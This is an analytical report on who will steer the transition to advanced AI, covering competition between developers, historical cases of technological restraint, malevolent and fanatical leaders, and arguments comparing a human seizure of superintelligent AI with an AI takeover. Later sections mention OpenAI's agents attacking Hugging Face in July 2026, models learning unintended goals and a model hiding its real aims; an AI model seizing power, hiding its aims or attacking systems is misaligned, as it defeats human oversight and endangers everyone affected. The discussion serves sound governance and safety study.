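A trajectory, or path, through the transition consists of who builds advanced AI, how quickly, under what rules, and who gets to use it. Early differences between paths matter most if they last. In *The first future and the best future*, Grace (2024) thinks there is a good chance they will, because the systems people build now shape the next ones. For example, Grace would expect quite different events to follow if the first roughly human-level AI were an emulation of a human brain. But some early differences disappear. Allan Dafoe, a political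 scientist who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that Germany and Japan returned to their pre-war growth paths within a decade of the Second World War.

### "Most probable" and "probable"

The probability of a path depends on how specifically one describes it. "AI changes the economy" is almost certain, but it doesn't help anybody decide what to do. "Anthropic builds the first advanced AI in March 2029" is very improbable, as is any other path described in that much detail. A useful list of paths separates outcomes that call for different actions and describes them at about the same level of detail.

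Three conditions must hold for today's leaders to set the path. The chips, money and staff must stay concentrated among a few actors, the leaders must keep their lead until the decisive choices are made, and no outside force, such as a war or a popular revolt, must take those choices away from them. Suppose, for illustration, that the probabilities are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, each assuming the earlier conditions hold.

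| What happens | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The leaders set the path | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 | 0.34 |
| A few actors still hold the means, but newcomers take the lead | 0.8 × 0.3 | 0.24 |
| The leaders keep their lead, but an outside force intervenes | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4 | 0.22 |
| The means spread to many actors | 1 − 0.8 | 0.20 |

The leaders' path is the most probable of the four, with a probability of 0.34, but about two times in three something else happens. The ranking also depends on how one divides the outcomes. If the 0.34 consists of 0.22 for paths that companies set and 0.12 for paths that governments set, the most probable single outcome is that newcomers take the lead. If three equally placed companies share the whole 0.34, each has a probability of about 0.11 of setting the path.

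Each of the three conditions would need a probability of about 0.8 for the leaders' path to be more likely than not. But the calculation may understate how much early actors matter, because a company can lose its lead and still have shaped what follows, as Google did with the transformer. If that happened in a quarter of the cases where newcomers take over, the early actors' total would rise from 0.34 to 0.40.

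### Replacing the leader

The argument holds only if competition takes away some of the leaders' choices but leaves others that matter. People can overlook this possibility if they treat any pressure as irresistible. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, suspects that people who worry about AI often make this mistake, for instance by treating the economic incentives to build it as all-powerful and any disincentive as negligible.

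One way to find out how much freedom remains is to imagine that someone with different values takes over the leading company while its rivals stay the same, and then go through the company's decisions one at a time. The result depends on the company's slack, or how much it can give up and still lead. Money, loyal customers and legal protection can all provide slack, but time is the easiest to measure.

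In the example below, a careful leader wants to take each precaution and a careless one wants to take none. The table shows whether replacing the careless leader with the careful one changes what the leading company does if its rivals never slow down.

| Precaution | Delay | Rival 4 weeks behind | Rival 13 weeks behind | Rival 60 weeks behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | 2 weeks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
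| Extra round of tests | 8 weeks | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pause | 52 weeks | No | No | Yes |

A careful company with a 13-week lead could pause for a year, but a rival would pass it after 13 weeks and, as the new leader, would decide what to do next. A long lead also makes a bad leader more dangerous, since a company 60 weeks ahead could use the time to build up its own power instead of testing its models.

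An actor whose lead is long enough to set the path also escapes much of the competition in step 3. If the lead is short, early-placed actors may still be the ones who build advanced AI, but competition shapes much of how they do it. Steps 3, 4 and 5 can therefore all be true only if the leader has a moderate lead.

Some decisions take almost no time, so even a rival a few days behind would hardly affect them. For example, Anthropic chose which companies got Mythos first, and every developer decides who sits on its board. Another leader might make these decisions differently, however close the race was.

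The US government has more room to slow down than any American company because its only close rival is China. If China were in the lead, the pace might change, since Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. But China's restraint may be partly due to its shortage of chips, and a Chinese government with a clear lead might want to keep it as much as President Trump wants to keep the American lead.

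### What happens when leaders really change

A new national leader's effect on economic growth is hard to measure because economic trouble often brings down the old one. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying 57 leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000. The timing of such deaths is unrelated to the economy, so any unusual change in growth afterwards is probably due to the change of leader. They found that growth did change, and estimated that a leader who is one standard deviation better raises annual growth by 1.5 percentage points.

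Economic growth changed after the deaths of autocrats but not after the deaths of democratic leaders, and the effect was strongest for autocrats who had no parties or legislature to contest their rule. This is consistent with slack determining how much a leader matters, although parliaments and voters limit a president differently from how rivals limit a company. The method can also miss a leader's effect when the successor is similar to the leader who died. If every plausible head of an AI company has similar views, replacing one with another will change little, even if the position gives them great freedom.

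Easterly and Pennings found in *Leader Value Added* that it is hard to tell which leaders are good for growth. Few individual leaders had a statistically significant effect on growth, and the average growth rate during a leader's tenure was largely useless as a measure of the leader's contribution. Leaders may therefore matter in general even though outsiders cannot easily identify the good ones.

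Nobody has done a comparable study of AI companies, but we can compare the safety practices of competing companies. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic scored 2.66 out of 4, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. If competition determined safety practices, the grades should be closer together.

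However, the companies moved in the same direction on some of the most burdensome commitments. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped their promises to pause, as Anthropic did. Between 2024 and 2026, all four also reversed earlier bans on military use. This roughly fits the table above, in which a change of leader affects the least burdensome precautions first.

The index cannot show whether a company scores well because of its values or because it has resources to spare. The three companies with the best grades are also the three that have held the capability record, so they may have more to spend on safety work. A company's practices also don't depend only on who runs it. Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported, though Zuckerberg and Musk remained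 in charge.

When Trump cut off Anthropic in February 2026, Altman announced OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic Rejects Government Use of Its AI for Surveillance and Weapons*. Anthropic's refusal therefore did not stop the military from getting frontier AI. At most, it changed the terms of that access, and only if OpenAI's limits are binding.

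### How competition selects technologies

Scholars have long argued about how far people control technological change. Those who study a single invention closely see inventors and officials making choices that could have gone otherwise, while those who study long periods see trends that nobody chose, such as the steady increase in the number of transistors on a chip. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), Dafoe argues that each view may be right at its own scale, much as wind explains the ripples on a sea and the moon explains its tides.

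Dafoe attributes the long-run trends to economic and military competition. Any group can ignore a new technology, but if one group adopts it and becomes richer or stronger as a result, the others eventually have to adopt it too or lose resources to that group. This can happen without a war, because governments and companies try to foresee what they will need to compete and adapt in advance.

Dafoe's main example is Japan, whose Tokugawa rulers turned away from firearms for roughly two centuries. They gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns. Historians dispute how completely Japan gave up guns, but it fell far behind in military technology. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships, demonstrated their cannon, and promised to return with more ships. After about fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could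 from the West.

Japan could choose differently as long as stronger countries left it alone. Rob Wiblin, interviewing Dafoe, pointed out that the sea helped, because a country on the Asian steppe would have had to fear invasion much sooner. Dafoe adds that military competition has declined a great deal in modern times, although a warning about losing ground to an adversary can still push a government to reform. So competition puts less pressure on a group that is hard to attack, has few serious rivals, or loses little by doing without the technology.

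It also matters how quickly competition reverses an unusual choice. Japan's choice lasted two centuries before competition reversed it, but an AI company that falls behind may lose customers within months. Rivalry between states works at a speed somewhere in between. If the transition takes only a few years, the decisive period could end before any rival had punished a government for an unusual choice about AI. A leader with a decisive strategic advantage would be freer still, because nobody could force it to change course as Perry forced Japan.

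Dafoe doubts that early choices have as much lasting effect as people often think. He accepts that investments create momentum, as when a city built for cars is hard to turn into one for pedestrians. But he believes that many technologies won because they were more practical, and would have won even if people had invested heavily in an alternative. The central ideas behind neural networks came long before computing was cheap enough to make them useful. Once it was, any doctoral student could experiment with them, so somebody would probably have made the breakthrough.

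Training with human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to guide its training, is a useful test of how much values matter. Researchers who were worried about advanced AI developed it, and it helped make chatbots good products. Dafoe suggests that without them the technique might still have arrived about two years later, because customers want models that do as they ask. On this view, a leader's values matter less for safety work that customers will pay for anyway than for problems that do not yet harm the product, such as a future model that hides its real aims.

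Dafoe nevertheless said in the interview that the ideas and character of a few people matter a great deal at pivotal moments, and that he joined DeepMind partly to advise and support its leaders. His job gives him a stake in that opinion, but it is consistent with his theory, because competition can determine which technologies spread over a century and still leave a few people free to decide what happens in a particular year.

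### Technologies that people held back

Grace thinks that people make real choices in the face of economic forces "feebler than commonly thought", and that they have given up powerful technologies in many cases. There would be few such cases if competition made every powerful technology inevitable. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas surveys dozens of them in *Paths Untaken* (2022), including the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered, most of which they abandoned.

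Human cloning is one of Grace's better examples. Scottish scientists announced the cloned sheep Dolly in 1997, but nobody is known to have produced a cloned human baby since. Countries have largely avoided cloning people and genetically modifying babies, even though there is no agreement among all of them and Grace thinks both could make a country more competitive. A Chinese court sent a scientist to prison after he edited the genes of babies. But the temptation may be fairly weak. A government that bred cleverer citizens would wait twenty years or more for the benefit, so competition would put little pressure on the countries that refused.

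The ban on biological weapons led some states to stop developing them, but it could not ensure that a determined rival would stop too. The United States gave up its programme in 1969, which was easier because it already had nuclear weapons and did not need biological ones as a deterrent. Most countries have since joined the treaty that bans biological weapons. The Soviet Union also joined, then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

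Britain and France built a supersonic airliner, Concorde, which carried passengers from 1976 to 2003. The US Congress stopped funding an American competitor in 1971, and in 1973 US regulators banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the noise. Concorde also burned a great deal of fuel and had few buyers, so it is hard to say whether public objections or high costs did more to limit supersonic travel. In 2025 Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban, which shows that restraint based on a rule can end when the government changes.

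Attempts at restraint have also failed. In October 1949 a committee of scientists advising the US government on nuclear energy recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union had just tested its first atomic bomb, and President Truman approved the hydrogen bomb's development three months later. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) cites the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks about such weapons.

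Dasdan concludes that AI will be much harder to restrain than nuclear, biological or chemical weapons were. He argues that AI development is harder to verify, that the field is easier to enter, and that actors have both military and economic motives to pursue it. But his framework assumes that each actor does better by going ahead whatever the others do. That assumption fails if the danger is great enough to make the race a stag hunt, in which each actor does best by holding back as long as the others do too. Drones are also weak evidence about how rivals at peace would behave, because two countries at war are close to the worst case for restraint.

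### How people choose the cases

These examples cannot show how often restraint succeeds. Maas thinks people underestimate it because they remember dangerous weapons and forget those that nobody built. When a state gives up a weapon out of fear or principle, later observers may also assume the weapon would never have worked. But people who collect such cases can make the opposite mistake and count a technology as restrained when it failed for ordinary reasons. Maas lists early electric cars as a technology delayed by culture, because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine. Dafoe suspects costs and benefits explain most such outcomes.

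Maas has a longer list of about 160 candidate cases, many of which need much more study. Even if 40 of them turned out to be real, we couldn't calculate how often people have held back, because nobody has counted the equally tempting and worrying technologies that went ahead. The rate would be 40 percent if there were 60 of those, and 1 percent if there were 3,960.

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* at AI Impacts, Grace's research group, has a stricter rule for choosing cases. An actor must have had reason to expect substantial value from a technology and given it up because of harms that would not directly affect that actor. This excludes technologies that were merely too expensive. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists only three cases that the project had investigated by October 2023, and eleven more that seemed plausible.

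The three are geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that cooling the planet artificially could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth as much. Climate scientists and activists have still prevented most research on it. Challenge trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran one for covid until regulators had approved several vaccines without one.

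Those sums exaggerate the temptation, because a vaccine company could have kept only a small part of the benefit, with most going to the public. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. AI developers can keep much more of the value they create, and investors who expect this have given them tens of billions of dollars.

### What the cases suggest about AI

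Maas thinks restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop and had no profitable uses along the way, when one institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked the technology. These conditions apply less to AI, or not at all. Developers earn money from each generation of models, several companies compete to build the next one, and more than a billion people use AI.

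A rule on AI would also be harder to enforce than one on nuclear power. A nuclear power plant is easy to recognise during construction, whereas inspectors may struggle to tell a data centre training a dangerous model from one updating a search engine. An AI rule may also have to stop a larger share of projects. Two nuclear plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so a rule that stops most of them removes most of the risk, but if a single AI system could endanger everyone, a rule that stops nine developers out of ten may still fail.

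Other findings are more encouraging. In the United States, safety oversight made nuclear plants about ten times as expensive to build. Companies therefore built fewer and learned less about building them cheaply, which kept costs high. Limits on the use of AI could similarly slow its development by reducing the revenue and experience that go into the next model. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an online essay, argues that it is much easier to prevent an invention than to stop it from spreading afterwards, because few countries can produce major inventions but many can copy them. By this reasoning, restraint is more likely to work on the next frontier model than on abilities that open-weight models already have.

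The norms behind restraint can be fragile, though. Scientists treated research on geoengineering as taboo until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, and within two years the number of papers had risen more than twentyfold. Norms also differ between countries. Italy banned nuclear power while neighbouring France relied on it. A small country that banned advanced AI might therefore do little more than leave the work to other countries.

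The United States is in a different position because most of the world's AI compute is there and its export licences affect developers elsewhere. If Washington restrained AI, it would be an outside force on the companies, but the US government is also an early-placed actor. Someone who counts it among the leaders should move some of the 0.22 for outside intervention into the leaders' share. This makes step 4 more probable but less informative, because the leaders' path would then include both a race to superintelligence and a decision to stop it.

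## What makes an actor benevolent, malevolent or neither

If today's leaders set the path through the transition, a lot depends on what they want. On this argument, people should push for major players that are benevolent, or at least non-malevolent, but those who agree may mean quite different things by these words.

A benevolent person cares about other people's interests for their own sake, including those of strangers and opponents, and will give something up for them. A malevolent person is disposed to harm others, or to dominate them without regard for their interests. Non-malevolent people are the benevolent and a much larger group who mostly look after themselves and their families but would not ruin others to do it.

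One way to measure benevolence or malevolence is by the weight a person puts on someone else's gains. Someone who would pay up to $1 to give a stranger $100 has a weight of 0.01. A sadist's weight is negative, because they would pay to make the stranger worse off. A person whose weight is zero may be a harmless neighbour, but could become malevolent in this sense after gaining the power to push people aside.

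Because a company or a state has no feelings, calling it benevolent can mean that decent people control it, or that its rules and incentives make it treat people well whoever is in charge. For example, one participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* suggested that large restaurant chains often serve customers better than individual owners do, mainly because they have more reputation to lose rather than because their managers are kind.

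States can also treat some groups much better than others. King Leopold II ruled Belgium as a constitutional monarch while his agents brutalised the Congolese for rubber. Anyone who calls a government benevolent should therefore say towards whom. This matters for AI because most of the people it will affect cannot vote in the United States, and nobody can vote out China's leaders.

### Good intentions and four hard cases

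An actor can have good intentions but lack competence, caution, accountability or willingness to share power. In the late 1950s, a Soviet party chief in Ryazan promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production. He did it by slaughtering so many animals that production later collapsed. This could happen without anyone involved wanting a shortage. An accountable government might have avoided it, because farmers and journalists could have said that the promise was impossible.

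| Actor | Intentions | What protects other people | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A kind ruler whom nobody can remove | Good | The ruler's character | Mistakes, a change of character, a worse successor |
| A careful firm under a reckless government | Good | The firm's ability to refuse | The government compels it or finds another supplier |
| A selfish actor under strong institutions | Mostly indifferent | Courts, elections, customers | The institutions weaken |
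| A sincere fanatic | Good in the fanatic's own eyes | Opponents who can resist | Harm to everyone the ideology condemns |

Many people credit kind rulers with making their countries rich. Quartz's *Data proves it authoritarian leaders are bad for the economy* mentions Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Paul Kagame of Rwanda as common examples. Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, examined 133 countries from 1858 to 2010. They found no more autocrats with unusually good growth than chance would produce if leaders made no difference, but significantly more with unusually bad growth. This suggests that choosing an autocrat in the hope of getting a good one is a bad bet, though it doesn't show that kind autocrats are rare, because growth is a poor measure of kindness.

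A careful firm's influence over how AI is used depends on how hard the firm is to replace. When Anthropic refused to drop its last two restrictions on military use, the Pentagon turned to other suppliers. Anthropic's values still affected what it sold, but they did not determine what the government could do.

A selfish actor may be safer than either, as long as institutions keep working, because other people can bargain with such an actor. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, a short essay by the researcher David Althaus, gives the example of a developer whose cheapest training methods make AI systems suffer. If the developer only wants money, altruists could pay it to use a slightly less efficient method. It would be much harder to make a deal with a developer who wanted the suffering.

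Fanatics are the hardest case because they mean well by their own standards and may die for their cause. If good intentions were enough, many mass murderers would count as benevolent. This report counts fanatics as malevolent because of how they treat those outside the cause.

### The dark traits and the people who have them

*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020), the best-known study of malevolence and the long-term future, uses a narrower, psychological definition. It starts from four traits that psychologists call the dark tetrad. Machiavellian people manipulate and deceive others for their own ends and care little about morality. Narcissists have an inflated sense of their importance and need constant admiration. Psychopaths are bold, callous and impulsive, and feel little guilt. Sadists enjoy making others suffer.

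The traits tend to occur together, and many people have mild forms of them. Flattering one's boss, for example, is slightly Machiavellian. Althaus and Baumann call people malevolent only if at least some of the traits are very strong, as in someone who would kill former friends to secure power.

Their main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Stalin turned on his comrades and gave detailed instructions for torture. Mao enjoyed watching torture. Hitler ordered the filming of the hanging of the men who tried to kill him in 1944, and according to his minister Albert Speer, he loved the film and had it shown repeatedly. All three put enormous resources into personality cults.

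These cases show that such people can rule large countries, but it is harder to tell how much of the killing was due to their personalities. Historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm than in those who did good. Extreme ideologies and political chaos also contributed to the killing, and Althaus and Baumann accept that ideology has plausibly mattered much more than personality. But they point out that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and did far less harm. This suggests that personality mattered, though neither man faced the same circumstances as Stalin. The comparison also fits Jones and Olken's finding that a change of leader affects economic growth in autocracies.

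Malevolent people may be more common among leaders than in the general population, partly because narcissists and Machiavellians want power and fame more than most people. Their malevolent traits may also help them gain power. In a revolution, anyone reluctant to betray or murder is at a disadvantage. In a company, a ruthless negotiator may make money for the shareholders, who then have little reason to object. Power may also make people worse, in which case some of these traits are a result of having power.

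Althaus and Baumann describe several ways malevolent leaders could damage the long-term future. They may start wars, worsen arms races over AI, spread extremism and undermine the institutions that could stop them. Psychopathic people tend to take extreme risks, so one in charge of an AI project might ignore warning signs and release a system that nobody can control. Malevolent leaders may also be more willing to make threats and less willing to compromise, and an AI trained to serve them might behave the same way. In the worst case, a sadist with advanced technology secures permanent rule. Althaus and Baumann call the evidence for several of the broader links "fairly weak" and are only somewhat confident in them.

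### Keeping such people out of power

The proposal they develop most is a test of malevolence that is hard to cheat. Candidates for very powerful positions could take it, much as officials are now vetted for top-secret clearance. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors* suggests making non-malevolence a condition of holding political office or controlling powerful technologies.

No test for malevolence exists that is hard to fake. Most current measures are questionnaires or interviews, and a clever person can lie in both. Former colleagues could help, but a manipulative candidate may have charmed them. Brain scans might be harder to fake, but researchers would have to develop them using people with a diagnosis, who are often violent and impulsive enough to end up in prison. One widely used psychopathy checklist divides its 20 items into two groups, one covering cruelty and lack of guilt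 and the other covering impulsiveness and poor planning. Someone who scores high on the first group and low on the second may be the most dangerous, and is also less likely to get caught and so to be included in that research.

If malevolence is rare, even a good test will wrongly flag many people. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidates are malevolent, and the test catches 90 percent of them but also flags 5 percent of the others. It flags 9 malevolent candidates and about 50 harmless ones, so only 15 percent of the people it flags are malevolent. The malevolent candidate it misses may be the best liar of the ten. If 100 of the 1,000 were malevolent, two-thirds of the people flagged would be malevolent.

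Diagnosing politicians from a distance is even less reliable. Chamberlain trusted Hitler, and Truman thought Stalin would keep his agreements. People also tend to see malice in their opponents and excuse it in their own side.

A government could use a test for malevolence against its critics, as Althaus and Baumann acknowledge. According to van Voren's *Mr Sluggish Schizophrenia* (2021), Soviet psychiatrists forced thousands of dissenters into hospital, mainly with a diagnosis of "sluggish schizophrenia". *Politicization of psychiatry and the improvement of ethical standards in the 1970s* explains that the illness supposedly progressed slowly and often showed only in small changes of personality, so doctors could declare critics of the state legally incompetent without finding any psychosis. *Ending political abuse of psychiatry* reports systematic abuse in Romania too. Any ruler might similarly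 call an opposition leader "manipulative" or "callous".

Other measures limit bad leaders whether or not anyone can identify them. Althaus and Baumann favour promoting democracy, reducing political instability, rewarding parties for cooperating, and electing more women, because the dark traits are more common in men. They note that choosing officials by lot would at least make malevolent people no more common in office than in the population. They also think much of what works, such as the separation of powers, already exists.

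Althaus and Baumann recommend screening for the dark traits in anyone whose feedback trains powerful AI and anyone whose brain might one day be copied onto a computer. If parents come to select embryos genetically, Althaus and Baumann would like them to avoid embryos with the highest predicted levels of these traits, for instance the top 1 percent. They do not advocate genetic enhancement, and they consider public campaigning for such selection premature. A regime might use embryo selection to breed out rebelliousness and call the trait antisocial.

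### When the harm is sincere

Althaus later wrote about people who do terrible things out of conviction. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, which he co-wrote, defines fanatics by their absolute certainty, their division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and their readiness to use any means. Strong conviction alone does not make someone a fanatic. Martin Luther King, for example, held radical views for his time but was open to evidence, built coalitions and rejected violence.

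The essay classifies mass killings since 1800, excluding accidental famines and epidemics, and finds that fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst. It attributes 69 percent of the deaths to fanatical actors and less than 3 percent to democracies. Leaders of fanatical movements almost always have the dark traits, but their followers are often ordinary people looking for meaning, so a personality test for leaders would leave much of the problem unsolved.

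Classifying an actor depends heavily on judgement, as a dispute over American conduct in Indonesia shows. In 1965 and 1966, the United States encouraged an anti-communist purge there in which between 500,000 and 1 million people were murdered. An Indonesian sociologist raised this in the online discussion of *Long term risks from ideological fanaticism*, arguing that danger can also come from confident, seemingly rational states that think of themselves as benevolent. A co-author replied that the American role came from fanatical anti-communism and violated liberal principles. Another reader objected that communists excuse their own atrocities in the same way.

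If every atrocity by a liberal state counts as a lapse into fanaticism, the link between fanaticism and atrocity becomes true by definition. The author's better reply was that courts, elections and a free press help democracies discover and correct what they have done. That correction came too late for the Indonesian victims, and the reply supports accountability more than good values.

### Why non-malevolence may be the better target

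People disagree deeply about what a good future would be. A libertarian, a socialist and a devout Catholic would each choose a different benevolent ruler, but all three might reject a sadist. Althaus and Baumann therefore think keeping malevolent people from power is good according to almost all moral views.

The agreement is narrower than it looks. Approval of Stalin's historical role in Russian polls rose from 28 percent in 2012 to 63 percent in 2023. The essay on fanaticism also includes a survey of six countries. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11 to 14 percent of respondents agreed that people should create hell if it did not exist, as did 19 to 25 percent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. These figures include only respondents who also said elsewhere in the survey that the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain forever and that at least 1 percent of humanity deserved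 this.

Those figures are shaky, because only 1,084 of the 3,082 respondents met the criteria for inclusion and people may answer strange hypothetical questions without much thought. But the figures suggest that a sizeable minority might not object to a cruel ruler who punished people they thought deserved it. People can probably agree more easily on conduct than on character. Those with different ideals can agree that no leader may torture prisoners or cancel elections, and they can often tell when a leader has done so.

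The other reason to aim for non-malevolence is that the worst outcomes may be further from the average than the best attainable ones. If an average future is worth 0, a very good one 10 and a terrible one −100, preventing a 1 percent chance of the terrible future is worth ten times as much as adding a 1 percent chance of the very good one. Rizio and Skali's study of economic growth under autocrats fits this pattern, with harmful rulers common and helpful ones no more common than chance would predict.

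It may not hold for the very long run. A future under decent but unimaginative rulers could fall far short of the best one. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* argues that the chance of a near-best future is highest with roughly 10,000 to a million powerholders, if they differ as much as randomly chosen people do. If one person in 100,000 is strongly committed to the best possible future, a randomly chosen ruler will almost certainly not be, but a randomly chosen group of 100,000 has a 63 percent chance of including at least one such person, who could then bargain with the others.

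According to *The value of moral diversity*, a few idealists add little benefit if more than a tenth of the powerholders are "rivals", who want vast resources for incompatible purposes. Excluding malevolent people and fanatics could therefore help bring about the best futures as well as prevent the worst.

Non-malevolence is still a low standard. The actors in the race models are ordinary ones who fear losing, with no malevolent actors among them, yet many of the modeled races end in disaster. Althaus and Baumann themselves say that many of the world's biggest problems come mostly from incompetence, irrationality, indifference and failures of coordination. Someone who accepts non-malevolence as the standard for character would also need standards for care and accountability.

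### Whether one person in control would turn out kind

In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Seth Herd defends, with reservations, the idea of one person controlling an artificial superintelligence (ASI) that always obeys. Nobody else could hold that person to account, and most people find the idea frightening. Herd predicts a 90 to 99 percent chance of a good or very good outcome.

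Herd starts from the view that most people wish others more good than ill. Past rulers were cruel mainly because they feared rivals, wanted other people's labour or land, or listened to advisers who lied to them. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have no rivals to fear, wouldn't need anyone's labour, and could get the truth by asking it. Herd thinks competition for power corrupts people, while secure power would improve them over decades or centuries of reflection.

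Generosity would also be very cheap. Suppose the ruler's satisfaction grows with the logarithm of wealth, so that each doubling adds the same amount, and the ruler puts a weight w on everyone else's satisfaction. A ruler who keeps a share x of the world's wealth then chooses x to maximise

ln x + w ln(1 − x),

which leaves a share of w/(1 + w) for everyone else. If w is 0.01, they get about 1 percent. That sounds terrible, but if AI had made the world economy 1,000 times larger, 1 percent would be about ten times today's total output. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* similarly suggests that most people might end up all right even under a dictator, given enough abundance.

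The same formula shows how much depends on the ruler's character. If w is zero, everyone else gets nothing, and if it is negative, the ruler gains by making them worse off. The formula also leaves out freedom and assumes that the ruler's goodwill goes to the people who already exist. In the LessWrong discussion, one participant argued that a ruler might replace them with AI companions who were funnier, friendlier and more attractive. The same participant noted that Hitler protected his inner circle while murdering millions of others, but that he needed that circle to stay in power. Another replied that most of what people want, once they are fed and safe, is something from other people, which could be love but could also be fear.

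Herd's critics also doubt that reflection would help. Some malevolent people dislike their urges and would change them, but others see empathy as a weakness. Fanatics regard doubt as evil. The essay on fanaticism imagines a theocrat who gains control of a superintelligent AI in 2040 after a lifetime of ordering torture and executions. To learn the truth, he would have to accept that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. An AI that does what he wants might spare him that and reshape the world to fit his beliefs.

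Herd replies that an honest AI would flatter its owner only on request, and that people would remember asking. But a ruler who is certain of being right may be happy to ask for flattery. Herd's claim that secure power improves people is also hard to test, because no ruler has ever been that secure. He says openly that his main historical example, the treatment of serfs in imperial Russia, rests entirely on AI-generated accounts of the period.

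He estimates that the people most likely to gain control have a 1 to 10 percent chance of being truly horrible rulers. The risk depends on how they gain it. If 1 percent of the population is malevolent and each of them is 20 times as likely as anyone else to seize power, the chance that a successful usurper is malevolent is about 17 percent. Even a 5 percent risk of a horrible outcome would cancel out the benefit of a 95 percent chance of a good one if the horrible outcome were 19 times as bad as the good one is good.

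Herd thinks a single ruler may be the least bad practical option if the alternative is to give many people AI that can invent new weapons and improve itself, since one vicious owner could then attack everybody. Someone who expects defences to keep up with such weapons, or who thinks institutions could share control of the AI, has much less reason to accept the risk of a single ruler.

### A human takeover compared with an AI takeover

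Many people who work on AI safety worry most that an AI will take over against everyone's wishes. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) compares this with a person using AI to take over, and leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad. He presents the essay as a rough note and is less confident in it than in his other work.

He argues that evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty in humans, while developers reward their models for being helpful and honest and can watch them far more closely than anyone can watch a child. He therefore expects an average AI to meet human moral standards better than an average person.

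But if an AI has seized power, its developers' methods must have failed badly, so its values are more likely to be bad than the average AI's. Davidson thinks the failure might be partial. The developers could have taught the AI to care about people but failed to teach it not to seek power on their behalf. Similarly, a person who seizes power probably has unusually strong dark traits. People are also more likely than AI to be vengeful or sadistic. Davidson grants that a dictator who is secure and rich has less reason to mistreat anyone, which is close to Herd's argument.

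Davidson's optimism about AI depends on training that may not last. He expects future models to learn mostly from automated tasks that reward success, with a smaller share of training devoted to kindness. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 has strengthened that concern. It makes a chatbot's good manners weaker evidence of how an AI with real power would act, though it does not show that the agents were malevolent.

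Several readers on LessWrong disagreed with him. One pointed out that AI systems have often learned goals their trainers did not intend. For example, a medical system learned to recognise rulers in photographs instead of tumours. An AI with a strange goal might wipe out humanity without cruelty, just because people were in the way, whereas very few humans want everyone dead. Another reader answered that no human has ever had the power to kill everyone, so nobody knows how many would. The first reader thought even a brutal human ruler would leave survivors who might one day live in a better world. That hope is much weaker if the ruler can use AI to live indefinitely and put down every rebellion.

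## Whether backing better actors improves the outcome

Someone who can tell a decent actor from a dangerous one may still do harm by helping the decent one, because a stronger competitor gives its rivals a reason to hurry. People who want better actors to lead the transition have tried four strategies, which affect the race differently.

People who want to back better actors can found a careful developer, as the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic meant to do, or support an existing one. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that Holden Karnofsky helped to lead, gave OpenAI $30 million in its early years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. He later discussed whether he regretted the grant in an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Employees and directors can try to improve an actor from within. Citizens, companies and officials can help one country or alliance stay ahead of the others.

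| Strategy | Example | Direct effect on the race |
|---|---|---|
| Found a careful developer | OpenAI in 2015, Anthropic in 2021 | Adds a competitor |
| Support an existing developer | The grant to OpenAI | Lengthens a leader's lead, or helps a follower close it |
| Improve an actor from within | Employees who petition for a slower pace | Adds no competitor |
| Help a country or alliance stay ahead | Campaigning for tighter chip controls | Lengthens one side's lead and may alarm the other |

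### Competition and caution

Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *How to make the best of the most important century?* describes two ways of thinking about such choices. In the "competition" frame, the most important question is which governments, companies and people are in charge when advanced AI arrives. In the "caution" frame, the most important question is how they reach that point. The worst outcome in the caution frame is AI that pursues its own goals and pushes humanity aside, and the next worst is a scramble in which countries use advanced AI to outpace or attack one another.

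The two frames often lead to opposite actions. Someone in the competition frame might invest in a laboratory with wise leaders so that it develops advanced AI first, while someone in the caution frame might discourage any investment in AI research. But the frames can also overlap. A cautious person may favour moving fast now if it gives one country a large enough lead to slow down later. Anthropic's position is close to this.

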